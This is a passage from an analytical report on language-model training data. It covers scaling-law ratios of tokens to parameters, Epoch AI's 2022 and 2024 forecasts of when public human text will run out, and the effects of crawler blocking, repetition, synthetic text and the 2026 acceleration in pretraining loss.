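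How much is still unclear. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 280 training runs and calculated the best combinations for different numbers of experts. The table below shows the tokens per active parameter that follow from their results.

| Compute (FLOP) | Dense model | Model with 32 experts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 37 | 6.5 times |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 20 | 4.0 times |
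| 10²² | 4.7 | 11 | 2.4 times |

The optimum for their dense models is about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of Chinchilla's, so only the relative increase is useful for comparison. That increase shrinks as compute grows. If it kept shrinking at the same pace, it would disappear before 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used. But the largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count, so the projection may well fail at that scale.

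The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, while tasks that rely on memorised facts kept improving as the ratio fell. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3 is close to the best ratio for reasoning, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with about 153 tokens per total parameter, is heavily overtrained. Across these results, estimates for DeepSeek-V3 range from hardly overtrained to 20 times the ideal ratio.

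### Data growth and compute growth

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's headline figure. The regression on the same page gives 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For the language models trained with the most compute, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020.

If compute grows 4.4 times a year, the scaling laws imply very different growth in data:

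| Rule | Data growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, C^0.27 | 1.5 times | 7 times |
| Chinchilla, √C | 2.1 times | 41 times |
| Observed in large language models | 2.4 times | 80 times |

If compute grows 5 times a year, Chinchilla's rule requires data to grow 2.2 times a year. Data has grown slightly faster, at 2.4 times a year, so the number of tokens per parameter, r, has risen. With r included, the square-root formula becomes D = √(rC/6). Data growth of 2.4 and compute growth of 4.4 times a year imply that r grew by 2.4²/4.4, or about 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.1 times a year is much higher, partly because it starts in 2022 and covers only open-weight models, many of them small or sparse.

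The same formula can separate how much of the growth in data between two models came from more compute and how much from a higher ratio. DeepSeek-V3 processed 49 times as many tokens as GPT-3. Its compute was 11 times as large, which accounts for a factor of 3.3, and its higher ratio accounts for the remaining factor of 15. Llama 3.1-405B processed 52 times as many tokens as GPT-3, but compute accounts for a factor of 11 and the higher ratio for a factor of less than 5.

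Much of the growth in data after GPT-3 thus came from a change in how developers divided compute between parameters and text. Moving from GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter to Chinchilla's 20 multiplies the text by 3.4 at the same compute, but this is a one-time gain. Overtraining can continue for longer, though it would use up the available text sooner, and each further doubling of the text at a fixed budget halves the number of active parameters. Data can keep outpacing the square root of compute only if active parameter counts grow more slowly than that square root.

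The data trend also leaves out the closed developers that spend the most on compute. Epoch AI's estimates of Grok-3's training compute range from 3.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio, a dense model trained with that much compute would need 34 to 39 trillion tokens. Alibaba used about as many tokens to train Qwen3, with roughly a hundredth of the compute.

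## When was human text expected to run out, and why did the date move?

Datasets for large language models have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, while the stock of public human-written text probably grows by 10% a year at most. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need as many tokens as all the usable text contains. Researchers call this running out of data, although any number of developers can train on the same text, each more than once. They would run out only of new human text to add to their datasets.

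Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the two best-known forecasts. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out around 2024, but in 2024 they moved the date to 2028.

### The 2022 forecast

The first forecast separated high-quality text, the kind that developers normally used for language models, from everything else online. To estimate the high-quality stock, Villalobos and colleagues added up digitised books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion). They assumed that these sources made up 30–50% of all high-quality text, as they did in the datasets of the time, and that most of the rest came from the web. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Some of the inputs were very rough, and they wrote "I don't trust this estimate" about one figure for the number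 of books published each year.

One projection of demand extended the past growth of datasets. The other took Epoch AI's forecast of available computing power and used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate how much text would make the best use of it. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues explained in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) that extending past growth alone could mislead, because that growth depended on an abnormally large increase in compute. The table gives the median year in which demand would match each stock, with 90% intervals.

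| Stock | Projected from past growth | Projected from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

According to the published summary, high-quality text would run out before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. The two methods gave similar dates for high-quality text because the limit was near. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were already more than a tenth of the estimated stock, so the growth rate had little time to affect the date.

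Press coverage often left out the caveats. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues called their assumptions, which did not allow for major innovations in data efficiency, "unrealistic". Based on a poll of Epoch AI staff, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%.

### The 2024 forecast

The second version no longer separated curated text from ordinary text and started from the whole indexed web, the pages that search engines list.

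| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share worth keeping | – | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeated use | – | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

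Multiplying the central estimates for pages, bytes per page and tokens per byte gives about 440 trillion tokens. The median of 510 trillion is a little higher because it comes from a simulation that draws each input from its whole range.

The number of pages is the least certain input. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it by choosing 100 words, measuring the share of pages containing each one in a large web sample, and looking up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word. Google's programming interface (API), which they used, also reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page.

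A check based on estimates of how much text internet users upload each year, added up over time, gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. This total includes pages that search engines can't reach and serves as an upper bound.

Much web text is spam, boilerplate or duplication. Villalobos and colleagues judged, from experiments in which filtering improved models, that developers could use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. The middle of that range, about 20%, leaves roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens.

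The last adjustment is for repetition. A 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training repeatedly on the same text was worth, at most, as much as having 3 to 15 times more data. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper figure to 5, because gains near 15 would take so many passes over the data that training would be very inefficient. A factor of 3 to 5 turns 100 trillion distinct tokens into about 400 trillion effective ones, the figure in their main chart. Epoch AI's summary of their paper uses a factor of 2 to 5, which gives roughly the 300 trillion usually quoted.

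Villalobos and colleagues again combined a projection based on past growth with one based on compute. Their median estimate was that a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Overtraining, or training on more tokens per parameter than the recommended Chinchilla ratio, uses up the stock sooner. At five times that ratio, the stock would be fully used in 2027, and at 100 times, in 2025. At a fixed compute budget, the text needed grows with the square root of the ratio. Raising the ratio fivefold therefore multiplies the text needed by √5, or about 2.2, which is one year's growth if compute grows fivefold each year. Raising it a hundredfold multiplies the text needed by 10, which is almost three years' growth.

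After reaching the limit, developers could still make progress for a while by training larger models on the same dataset. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the gains could match those from up to about 100 times more compute before levelling off. The corrected Chinchilla equation gives a somewhat lower limit. About half of the avoidable loss in a compute-optimal model comes from having too little data, so even an infinitely large model would remove only the other half. A developer with unlimited text could get the same improvement with about 56 times more compute.

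### Why the date moved

The estimated stock of good text rose about thirtyfold, from roughly 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Epoch AI's summary attributes the change to two findings from 2023:

- Researchers showed with a dataset called RefinedWeb that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections. Much more web text therefore counted as high quality, which enlarged the stock about fivefold.
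- Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which added a factor of 2 to 5.

Together, these factors make the stock 10 to 25 times larger, which accounts for most of the 30-fold increase. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, they take 3.9 years longer to reach a stock 30 times larger, which matches the move from 2024 to 2028. The new estimate of past dataset growth was higher than the old one, which by itself would have made the date earlier.

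Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. This exceeded the 2022 forecast's central estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text, almost exactly when demand was forecast to reach that limit. The limit didn't hold because developers used filtered web text that the 2022 estimate had not counted.

That month, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*, Stanford University's annual AI Index repeated the old warning that companies could run out of text within months, while Epoch AI was already preparing to revise the date.

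### Is the 2024 forecast on track?

Publicly reported dataset sizes are consistent with human text running out in the late 2020s. The table projects the size of the largest reported datasets using the growth rate since GPT-3 (2.4 times a year) and the slower rate since Llama 3 (1.8 times a year).

| Starting point | Growth per year | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
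| Qwen3: 36 trillion, April 2025 | 2.4 times | mid-2026 | autumn 2027 | early 2028 |
| MiMo-V2.5: 48 trillion, April 2026 | 2.4 times | early 2027 | mid-2028 | autumn 2028 |
| MiMo-V2.5: 48 trillion, April 2026 | 1.8 times | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | late 2029 |

The column for 100 trillion matters because the forecast treats repetition inconsistently. The effective stock includes the benefit of repeating text, but Epoch AI's dataset sizes count each token once. If the stock is also counted without repetition, a developer would have used all the distinct text worth keeping at about 100 trillion tokens, a year or two before the usual date. Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens would be almost half of that, although they include images and audio.

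An estimate based on compute gives a similar date. The effective stock could support a compute-optimal training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows 5 times a year, it would take 2.9 years to increase by the remaining factor of 100, reaching the limit in mid-2028.

Human text was projected to run out in 2025 if models were overtrained 100-fold, but no developer is known to have used 300 trillion tokens that year. Qwen3 was trained on 82 times as many tokens per active parameter as Chinchilla, but with far less compute than the largest runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times. A dense model overtrained 100-fold with all of Grok 4's compute would process about 400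 trillion tokens, as much as the entire effective stock. Some closed laboratory may therefore have reached the limit already, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

Epoch AI itself later leaned towards an early date, writing in *AI in 2030* (September 2025) that public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027". Published dataset sizes make that date look too early for the effective stock, though not unreasonable for distinct text. The report also concluded that developers were unlikely to run out of training data overall, because they could use synthetic data, images and video as well.

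### How much difference would more or less text make?

The size of the stock of human text has surprisingly little effect on the date it runs out. If training datasets grow 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock delays the date by about nine and a half months, and halving it brings the date forward by the same amount.

Private text is the largest untapped source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens and messaging apps hold another quadrillion. Using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half and would violate users' privacy on an enormous scale. No single company has access to all of it, either. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1.35 quadrillion, but it is uncertain how well they can replace text.

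Website owners are meanwhile closing off some public text to AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Within a year, owners had told AI crawlers to stay away from sites that supplied about 5% of its tokens. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28%. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

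If developers lost 28% of the whole stock, the date would arrive less than five months sooner. The loss would probably be smaller, because a new block doesn't remove pages that developers have already collected. But the sites that block crawlers include some of the best sources of new writing, so losing their text could lower quality more than losing the same number of tokens from other sites.

### Repetition and synthetic text

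The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so repetition can't be counted again as a way around the limit. There is good evidence that training on the same text a few times works. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating data or adding code could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. Training on the remaining quarter four times would restore the original number of tokens.

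Many more passes over the same text work less well, so the 2024 forecast's two adjustments, for filtering and for repetition, conflict. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it more often. Patel and Han cite a 2026 study which found that dozens of passes over strictly filtered text gave worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. Overtraining worsens the conflict because it needs more text. Developers of large models may therefore prefer to keep more mediocre text, which would enlarge the stock but make the average token less useful.

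Synthetic text is a better remedy for a shortage of human text now than it was in 2024. That year, Villalobos and colleagues considered it reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. Developers have since begun to include it routinely in training data.

Rewriting existing text seems to work better than repeating it. Moonshot tested this by training an early version of Kimi K2 on the same encyclopedia text, with either ten passes over the original wording or one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model scored about 24% with the original wording and 29% with the rewritten versions.

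The experiment shows that rewriting helps a model absorb facts, but rewriting adds few facts that weren't in the source. The experiment also covered only one kind of text and one test. Public research has not measured well how far synthetic text can extend a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens. Patel and Han did not test this, and they warn that if synthetic text proved to have small benefits, the main source of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would stall.

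### Learning more from the same text

Developers can also improve a model without finding more text. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by 3.7. Over six years, those reductions average about a factor of 1.5 a year from data and 1.2 from recipes.

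These gains don't show that better data can replace more data, because some of them came from having far more text to choose from. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the later ones drew on crawls of the whole web. Filtering a fixed web must also yield less eventually. The largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text.

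Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues, more optimistically, that AI systems could invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. If they did, the size of the web would hardly matter. This prediction depends on future algorithms, whereas the forecasts for 2028 are based on roughly the present ones.

### Does the 2026 jump in pretraining bear on data?

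In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

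The slow years have simpler possible explanations than a shortage of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in scaling to a lack of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

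OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and progress on code may not reflect progress on text in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that a change of tokenizer could have affected the comparison, although he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar series for Anthropic, in which loss also falls over time.

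Faster progress in 2026 is evidence that a lack of text had not yet halted pretraining. It doesn't show whether OpenAI found more human text, generated synthetic text, or made better use of the text it already had.
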